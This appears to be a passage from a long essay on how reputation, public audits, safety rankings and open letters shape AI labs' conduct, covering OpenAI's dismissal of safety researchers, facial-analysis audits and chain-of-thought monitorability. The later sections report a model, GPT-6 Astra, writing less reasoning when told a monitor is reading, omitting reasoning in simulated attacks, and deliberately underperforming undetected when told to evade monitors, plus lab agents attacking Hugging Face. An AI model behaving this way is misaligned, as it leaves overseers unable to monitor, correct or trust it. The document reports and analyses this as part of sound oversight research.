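Labs can also restrict what their current employees tell other researchers. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what counted as appropriate to publish. He said this discouraged employees from publishing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything a person can. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

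If he was right, reputation has less effect in both directions. Outside researchers cannot cite a worrying result that a lab keeps to itself, and the employee who found it cannot earn respect for it elsewhere. Labs have good reasons to check papers before publication, because a description of how a model works could help a competitor or an attacker. But outsiders rarely learn what a review removed, or whether the cuts protected a secret or the company's image.

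Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he made the claim, and his account is more than two years old. The company has since published research on measuring monitorability and released its tests for others to use. It has also let some employees criticise it in public. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote that he disliked much of what OpenAI did but was very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

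After The Information's article about Astra, OpenAI investigated who had leaked the details. Its security team questioned Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who also worked on safety, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said that the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats were set to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers about a week later. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

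OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said the breach went beyond what they had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It later told NPR that each of them had violated its policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

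The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The three also say that they never received a written explanation. Each described a different reason given at the time:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR had been his job during the Hugging Face investigation.
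- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking.
- **Wang** said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, and reported it immediately.

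An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that Wang's access was not itself a problem. She said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. A company tracing a leak has reason to worry about self-deleting messages. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley regard them as a basic security precaution.

On 8 October, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to its board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had talked to board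 members and senior executives about their outside contacts.

OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere. He thought clear rules on outside contact would be an important early test.

A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In early 2026, OpenAI also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed allowing erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. These cases make some people suspicious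 of OpenAI's explanation in October, but they do not show that it was untrue. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for keeping details of a dismissal private.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the researchers' high standing did not protect their jobs. It did make the dismissals more damaging to OpenAI, since people outside the company quickly defended them. The House Democrats asked Altman in their letter of 29 October to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

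The three say that their former colleagues are now frightened. Balesni wrote that some were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

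All these reports come from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in showing that OpenAI did harm. Mowshowitz noticed that current employees had not commented, which could reflect fear or ordinary caution about a colleague's dismissal. But contact with outsiders could decline even if OpenAI had a good reason for its decision, because employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe and may find it easiest to avoid them all.

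## Public tests and rankings of companies

An outsider with no access to a company and no allies on its staff can test its product and publish the result with the company named. Customers can then compare the product with its rivals, journalists can report the differences, regulators can cite the result, and competitors can advertise a better score. A company that does badly can fix the problem, say nothing or criticize the test. The tester's reputation matters most when the company criticizes the test, because people who cannot judge the method have to decide whom to believe.

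Research on boycotts suggests when this kind of pressure works. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) proposed that boycotts threaten a company's resources mainly through media coverage. Using newspaper reports of US boycotts from 1990 to 2005, King found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received considerable coverage, especially if their reputation and sales had already suffered. Wider protest campaigns from about the same period did best against highly visible firms, when governments supported the cause or the media watched closely.

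King's result concerns the company's reputation and does not require the boycotters to be well regarded. By the same reasoning, a lab with fast-growing sales could ignore a bad score that would worry it after a scandal. But a boycott also takes away customers, while a bad score only gives them a reason to leave.

### Companies that an audit named, and companies it did not

The closest thing to a natural experiment on public testing comes from facial analysis, software that guesses characteristics such as gender or age from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++). Because light-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two existing collections of test photographs, they assembled pictures of members of parliament with a better balance of gender and skin type. They then had each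 product classify every face as male or female. MIT News reported that the error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men but reached almost 35 per cent for darker-skinned women.

The researchers followed a procedure similar to the one for reporting security flaws. They ran the tests in May 2017 and sent the paper to the three companies that December, without naming any of them in the text. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

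In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. They chose Amazon after learning that it was promoting its product, Rekognition, to the police, and Kairos, a small company, because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first audit | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Darker men, 2018 | Lighter women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
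|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 |

All three companies named in the audit improved most for darker-skinned women, for whom it had found high error rates. Those rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though IBM still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed about as badly in 2018 as the named companies had a year earlier.

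### What else could explain the gap

The comparison has a serious weakness, which Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they improved over the same period. If both had started with much higher error rates, they might have improved as much as the named companies, even without an audit.

The companies Buolamwini and Gebru chose might also have been more likely to update their software soon anyway, because the researchers considered market share, influence and whether a product had the functions they wanted to test. Microsoft's greater resources could explain why it did better than Kairos, but they cannot easily explain why it did better than Amazon, which was comparable in size to Microsoft and IBM.

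Kairos's chief executive took the criticism seriously. He wrote publicly about *Gender Shades* and said that the issue affected him personally as a minority founder in the industry, but his company's product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women that August. Either knowing about the problem motivated Kairos less than seeing itself in the results would have, or the small company needed more time to collect new training data.

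Some direct evidence suggests that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their updates, and IBM called its dealings with Buolamwini "a very fruitful relationship", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Each company also knew that its competitors had received results from the same test, so a company that did nothing risked standing out in the next round.

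The named companies could have tuned their software to this one test. The researchers had not shared their photographs with anyone before the second round, which makes direct copying unlikely, but the published paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the collection. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only the answers for which its software gave a confidence of at least 99 per cent. It reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, against the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini measured.

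The researchers' reputation cannot explain the difference between the named and unnamed companies, since all five could read the same paper by the same people. Their reputation may have helped the paper get noticed. Buolamwini was a graduate student, but she worked at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru was at Microsoft Research, whose parent company was one of those tested. An obscure group with identical results might have struggled to get into the *New York Times*. But the companies could check the main claim themselves by collecting a balanced set of photographs, which made the researchers' reputation less important.

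### Amazon attacks the test

Amazon responded very differently when it came to be the company with the worst result. The day after the findings appeared in January 2019, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud computing division, called them misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He made four main objections:

- **The wrong function.** The researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face. The police use facial recognition, which tries to match a face to a particular person. Wood said that the two relied on completely different technology and data.
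- **No confidence threshold.** Rekognition reports how sure it is of each answer. Amazon told police forces to disregard any match below 99 per cent confidence, and the researchers had not said what threshold they used.
- **An old version.** Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, after the test.
- **Different results in Amazon's own tests.** Amazon had classified more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

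Wood's objection about the version was fair, because the test dated from August. But an improvement in November does not show that the August result was wrong, and customers had been using the earlier software. Outsiders also could not examine Amazon's own test. The objection about thresholds was reasonable for police work, where a false match can lead to an arrest. However, the researchers had applied the same rule to every company, taking whichever answer the software rated more likely, and Microsoft had done well under it.

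In April about two dozen AI researchers answered Wood in an open letter. According to VentureBeat, they included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. The signatories wrote that Wood and a colleague had misrepresented the technical details. They said that many specialists consider facial analysis and facial recognition closely related, and that developers can use the same data to train both, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other.

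This is a fairly clear case of researchers lending their standing to less established colleagues. Raji and Buolamwini had the data, but reporters and customers could not easily tell whether Wood's technical objections were sound. After the letter, Amazon could no longer present the dispute as one between its experts and two people who had misunderstood the product. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that some signatories worked for Google, Microsoft and Facebook. This gave Amazon grounds to suspect those signatories' motives, but not those of the academics who signed.

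The letter also asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, arguing that no law or required standard protected civil liberties. Amazon continued these sales for another 14 months.

### A narrow repair

Amazon's Rekognition did get better at gender classification, the task that had embarrassed the company. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. Researchers had already publicly audited Microsoft and Amazon on this task, but nobody had audited Clarifai. The figures below are the gaps in accuracy, in percentage points, between the group each product classified best and the group it classified worst.

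| Company | Earlier public audit | Gap in classifying gender | Gap in estimating age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap in guessing gender, which auditors had tested, but a gap of about 29 points remained in guessing age, which auditors had not tested. *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks on which they have done badly in public. Age is harder to guess than gender, so audits probably don't explain all of the difference. Clarifai's smaller gap in age doesn't show that its system was better, because its estimates were right only 55 per cent of the time overall.

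Amazon's case also complicates the argument that public naming led to the repair. The improvements Wood described dated from November 2018, two months before *Actionable Auditing* came out. Amazon was already under pressure by then, because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had reported in the summer of 2018 that Rekognition wrongly matched members of Congress to criminals. The later test also used different photographs, so its figures cannot show how much Amazon's software improved after January 2019.

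A company that responds to a public test only by improving its score may leave other harms in place or create new ones. Raji, Gebru and their co-authors point out that software that classifies people as male or female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as intended. IBM tried to make its software fairer by building a collection of a million faces from Flickr photographs, without the consent of the people in them.

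*Gender Shades*, the first audit, also changed how others test. *Outsider Oversight* notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had regularly tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After *Gender Shades*, the institute examined 189 algorithms and found that some produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Because an official body now made the comparison, companies had less to gain from questioning the reputation of two researchers.

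### Why Amazon stopped selling to the police

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced that it would bar the police from using Rekognition for a year. Amazon said that Congress appeared ready to regulate the technology and that a pause might give lawmakers time to do so. The statement did not mention the audit.

*Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) reported that Amazon had not explained the timing of its decision. The obvious explanation is the protests over the death of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer had killed 16 days before the announcement. IBM had left the facial recognition business two days before Amazon's announcement. Amazon's shareholders had voted in late May on proposals about Rekognition, its facial recognition software, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.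 The ACLU (2020) pointed to the campaign it had led since revealing two years earlier that Amazon was selling the software to police.

The opinion of eminent researchers was not enough to make Amazon act in April 2019. The audit probably contributed over a longer period by giving other people evidence to cite. Amazon's shareholders cited *Gender Shades* in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. When the protests began, journalists and politicians already knew that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people.

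The ACLU of Washington (2021) reported that Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. The sequence of events suggests that better accuracy was no longer the main demand by then. Campaigners objected to the police having the technology at all, even if it recognised everybody equally well.

### Scores for openness

Companies can wait for the coverage of a single audit to pass, but this is harder when someone ranks them again every year. The longest-running ranking of AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It uses 100 indicators, each worth one point, to score what companies disclose about how they build their main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

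In October 2023, the ten companies in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored an average of 37 out of 100. Seven months later, the average for 14 companies on the same indicators was 58. The rise may not be entirely a response to public comparison, because the researchers had also changed how they collected the information. For the first edition, they searched for what each company had already published, while for the second they asked the companies to submit reports, which could include facts that had never been public.

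Companies responded by disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If every one of those disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, only slightly above the first edition's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from companies answering the researchers' questions. The questions were useful because the answers became public, but a company can earn a point for describing how it chose its training data without changing how it chooses it.

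In December 2025 the average fell to 40. The researchers had added companies and written new indicators that were in some ways more demanding, so the 2025 scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. They still concluded that transparency had deteriorated. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The leading labs scored in the middle. The researchers guessed that these labs want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see no reward for a very high one.

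That guess fits the facial recognition companies too, since a public comparison puts the most pressure on the lowest-ranked company. IBM's score is a partial exception. IBM sells largely to other businesses, which may ask more about a model's origins than individual subscribers do, so openness might attract customers to IBM but not to OpenAI.

### Scores for written promises

Other rankings are meant to measure safety more directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

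Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked for the non-profit SaferAI, published a reason and supporting quotations for each of their 780 scores. This evidence makes their ranking unusually hard for a company to dismiss as the opinion of a campaign group. A company that disagrees with a score can find the relevant passage and argue about it.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion. The result was 54 per cent, three times the median. It varied by subject:

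| Part of the framework | Best existing commitments combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The comparison makes it harder for a company to argue that a measure is impractical, since at least one competitor has promised it. It is weaker evidence that one company could keep all the promises at once. The gap is largest for governance, where companies can copy practices from other industries. Yet 7 of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most did not describe an executive responsible for risk.

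Stelling and colleagues expected their scores to encourage improvement partly through reputation, which can affect hiring and how regulators treat a company. But they scored companies' documents, which they warn may not reflect what companies do. A company could gain points just by adding a paragraph to its framework, and would get none for careful procedures it had never described.

Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had been revised to make commitments vaguer or less demanding, without a clear justification. They also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over serious steps such as pausing development. Public scoring had evidently not prevented this. California law may even encourage vague commitments, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A precise promise would improve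 a company's score, but it also creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has used 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, to evaluate AI companies. A panel of outside experts reviews the evidence and assigns US-style letter grades. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a lab could easily portray it as an opponent. The use of independent experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, makes it somewhat harder to dismiss the grades for that reason.

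In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In the December edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies received grades in the D range. No company in either edition scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's.

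A rise from C− to C in five months is too small to show that the index changed anything. The indicators and the experts on the panel vary between editions, and companies can supply extra information by answering the institute's questionnaire. A lab might improve its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy it already had. Publishing the policy would still be of some use to staff, who could then hold the lab to it.

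The grades by subject are more informative than the overall grades. Companies did better where they could point to a document or a test, and worst where they needed a convincing plan for a problem that nobody has solved. Public embarrassment cannot produce such a plan if a company's researchers don't have one. It might lead the company to spend more on looking for one, but neither edition contains good evidence of that.

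### One person's scorecard

AI Lab Watch was a scorecard of the labs' safety practices maintained by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. He read the labs' policies closely, listed their promises and wrote about whether they kept them. In 2024 he also offered to advise lab employees on safety, so he may have influenced the labs through their staff as well as through public criticism.

In April 2025 Stein-Perlman judged OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework "clearly better" than the old one, but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". His earlier criticism may have reached the people who rewrote it, but OpenAI had many other critics and its own reasons to revise a policy it had first published in 2023. His approval of some changes shows that his views and OpenAI's overlapped, but little about who had persuaded whom.

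In May 2025 he published a new scorecard and a second website on the companies' risk assessments. The next month he argued that most evaluations in the companies' reports did not support the claims the companies based on them. He stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch that September.

Specialists took Stein-Perlman's project seriously, and Stelling and colleagues list it with the AI Safety Index among earlier attempts to score the labs. But a ranking puts pressure on a company partly because the company expects to be ranked again, and a lab that disliked Stein-Perlman's scores only had to wait until one person lost interest in producing them. An institute with paid staff can promise another ranking the next year, though it is easier to accuse of having an agenda.

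### Two late system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card, an omission that critics could easily identify. Google described the release as experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

Researchers and journalists complained that Google had not reported on the model's safety, as it had promised governments it would. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page card. Policy researchers such as Peter Wildeford criticised it as sparse and late. The card included nothing about tests under Google's own safety framework, and Google added more detail at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its promise.

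Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published no card either. This time the best-known complaints came from safety researchers at competing labs. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation reckless. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI published a card on 20 August, 42 days after the release.

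| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 25 March 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Most prominent critics | Policy researchers, journalists and later British parliamentarians | Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| First card | 16 April, 22 days later | 20 August, 42 days later |
| What the company had said | A card would come with general availability | It had tested for dangerous capabilities |

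Barak and Marks had standing that should matter to xAI's engineers, who do similar work. They also worked for xAI's competitors, and Barak acknowledged that criticising a competitor was awkward. xAI still took almost twice as long as Google to publish a model card. The companies' own habits are a more likely reason than anything about the critics. Google had helped to invent model cards and routinely published them, so a missing one was a departure from its usual practice. xAI had not published one for its previous model, Grok 3.

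Both companies might have published their model cards even if nobody had complained. Google had said that it would, and xAI announced at the end of July that it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires documentation. The complaints are more likely to have affected the timing and contents of the cards, since Google added details that critics had found missing. People had been using both models for weeks before the cards appeared, so criticism of the cards' contents could not affect the decisions to release the models.

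## Shared proposals and open letters

A lab can dismiss a single critic as mistaken or hostile, but this is harder when dozens of respected researchers publicly support the same proposal. Their agreement may still count for less than their number suggests. Yaniv et al. found that extra opinions add little to the total weight people give to advice, and researchers who sign the same letter have often read the same arguments. Since 2023, safety researchers have jointly backed proposals ranging from a format for company policies to a halt in training the most powerful models, and labs have responded to these proposals very differently.

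### What insiders already agreed on

Many of the ideas that outsiders later pressed on the labs already had supporters inside the labs. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts at labs, universities and civil society organisations about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

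On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Support reached 98 per cent for assessing risks before release, testing models for dangerous capabilities, having third parties audit models, restricting how people use them, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Lab staff were the most favourable group, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, although the groups did not differ significantly on any single statement.

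The survey responses do not show that the labs agreed as companies. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the lab staff who replied were probably more supportive of such measures than the executives who set budgets and release dates. Some of the statements described things that labs already did or had said they would do, and agreeing with a statement did not commit anyone to act on it. Nearly all respondents supported third-party audits in 2023, but Anthropic did not give an outside evaluator access like an employee's until October 2026.

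Support was weakest for some measures that would have affected competition between labs. Telling other labs about a planned model scored 0.4 on average, avoiding sudden jumps in capability 0.6, and letting labs scrutinise one another 0.7. These averages were still positive, but they suggest that the consensus was strongest on precautions a lab could take alone.

### How safety frameworks spread

In 2023 ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. A company with such a policy states which capabilities it can handle with its current precautions, which test results would show that a model had exceeded them, and what it would do then, which could include halting training or release until its precautions were adequate. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey had overwhelmingly supported most of the components, such as tests for dangerous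 capabilities. ARC Evals combined them so that a test result would lead to a response the company had announced in advance.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with inspiring its approach. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found 12 frameworks to score.

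ARC Evals' reputation could help explain why Anthropic listened, since the group had already tested Claude and Anthropic knew its work firsthand. Reputation explains less about how the idea spread afterward. Once Anthropic had a policy, competitors without one looked careless, and governments soon asked for frameworks too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published theirs regardless of what they thought of ARC Evals.

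The policies also required little of the labs at first. A responsible scaling policy is in effect a conditional pause, and in 2023 the conditions seemed far off. Anthropic judged that year that its models were well below the level that called for its strictest precautions, so it had to write a document and run tests but did not have to stop anything. It removed its pledge to pause in 2026, when the models were far more capable.

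The frameworks have still had practical effects. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists precautions the company took as a result or at the same time. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly during development, encrypted saved copies, monitored everything the model did and wrote, and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. These measures were much more expensive than a policy document. However, OpenAI still released the model, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, which was reason enough to tighten security.

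### A recommendation about written reasoning

On 15 July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published the second proposal, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which was addressed to AI labs. It argued that models which reason in human language give people an unusual chance to catch misbehaviour, because a monitor can search the reasoning for signs of bad intent. It warned that labs might lose this chance through decisions made for other reasons. The 41 authors included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elizabeth Barnes of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. They also included senior people at the labs, among them Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

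"Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommends that developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability, which a lab could do without changing any decision. The paper also recommends that developers measure monitorability and report the results. It is easier to tell whether a lab has followed this second recommendation.

Twenty-one days later, OpenAI released gpt-oss and cited the paper to explain why it had not put direct training pressure on the models' reasoning. Given the short gap, OpenAI had probably decided how to train the models before the paper came out, although its employees who co-wrote the paper knew the argument earlier. One small drawback of the decision was that unrestricted reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's content standards, so the company told developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

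OpenAI did more on measurement. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described a set of tests, and in April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data, with code for calculating the scores. Another study, by researchers at OpenAI and three universities, examined whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. In one task, a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A model that can follow such an instruction might also be able to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

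The first results were reassuring. Across more than 13 leading models, the rate at which models could control their reasoning ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent, and most stayed below 10 per cent. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* recommended that labs track this score. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI did so straight away, starting with the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled its reasoning only 0.3 per cent of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI clearly adopted the recommendation, but its own researchers had helped to write it, so this is little evidence of outsiders' influence.

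Anthropic researchers also helped write the 2025 paper, but Anthropic did not look closely at the pressure on its own models' reasoning until METR asked about it that autumn. A developer can easily agree to consider a problem without checking whether it has that problem.

### Astra becomes harder to monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra could follow instructions to change its written reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens and are not directly comparable with the score for GPT-5.4, because longer reasoning is harder for models to control.

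Astra sometimes wrote less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading, and it wrote no reasoning in some successful simulated attacks. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI said most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although a model that behaves better overall can still be harder to catch when it misbehaves.

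Researchers disagreed about the cause. Two days before the release, The Information had reported on a technique known as recurrent depth. A model built this way passes its calculations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning without putting it into text. Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that the technique can reduce the computing power needed for each request at a time when customers are complaining about the price of the best models.

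Greenblatt wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* He had just investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and said that the lack of written reasoning would have greatly undermined that work. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring, and he and colleagues said it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder even without such changes in architecture. Tomek Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to the models' greater intelligence, but said he was deeply worried about it.

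*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) emphasizes the irony that Greenblatt, Pachocki and Korbak had all signed the 2025 paper. They agreed that monitorability was valuable, but that did not settle how much a lab should give up to keep it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". But the 2025 paper had asked labs only to consider the effects of their decisions, and OpenAI could say it had done that, since it claimed to have restricted its use of the technique. Adler was holding OpenAI to a stronger norm that many researchers may have believed in but the company had not clearly promised to follow.

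Several specialists worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI's competitors copied the technique and took it further, models might eventually reason in ways nobody could read. A recommendation addressed to each lab separately does little to prevent this, because a lab that holds back may lose customers to one that does not.

On 10 November OpenAI published data relevant to the dispute in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The paper examines two rough indicators of monitorability: how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that had become better at predicting text in the first stage of training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other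 models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

These findings partly support both sides. Pachocki was right that monitoring gets harder as models improve, but some architectural choices also contribute, and a lab has more freedom to avoid those. The evidence is still unsettled, because the study published in March had found that one kind of reinforcement learning made models much worse at controlling their reasoning. The effect may therefore depend on the type of training or on the model. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers also cautioned that models with more control were not always better at evading a monitor.

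The same report describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model writing out long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which becomes expensive over millions of requests. A lab that wanted to act on the 2025 paper might therefore have to spend more every time someone used its model to keep it easy to monitor.

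OpenAI measured and reported monitorability much as the paper recommended, even though the results made its flagship model look worse. The law may be part of the reason, because the European Union's code of practice requires this information in a report to its AI Office, as Constantin notes. There is much less evidence that the paper restrained OpenAI's design decisions. The company said it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit", but did not define the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has crossed it. Its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, was better still at evading monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

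### Four open letters

In its pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year.

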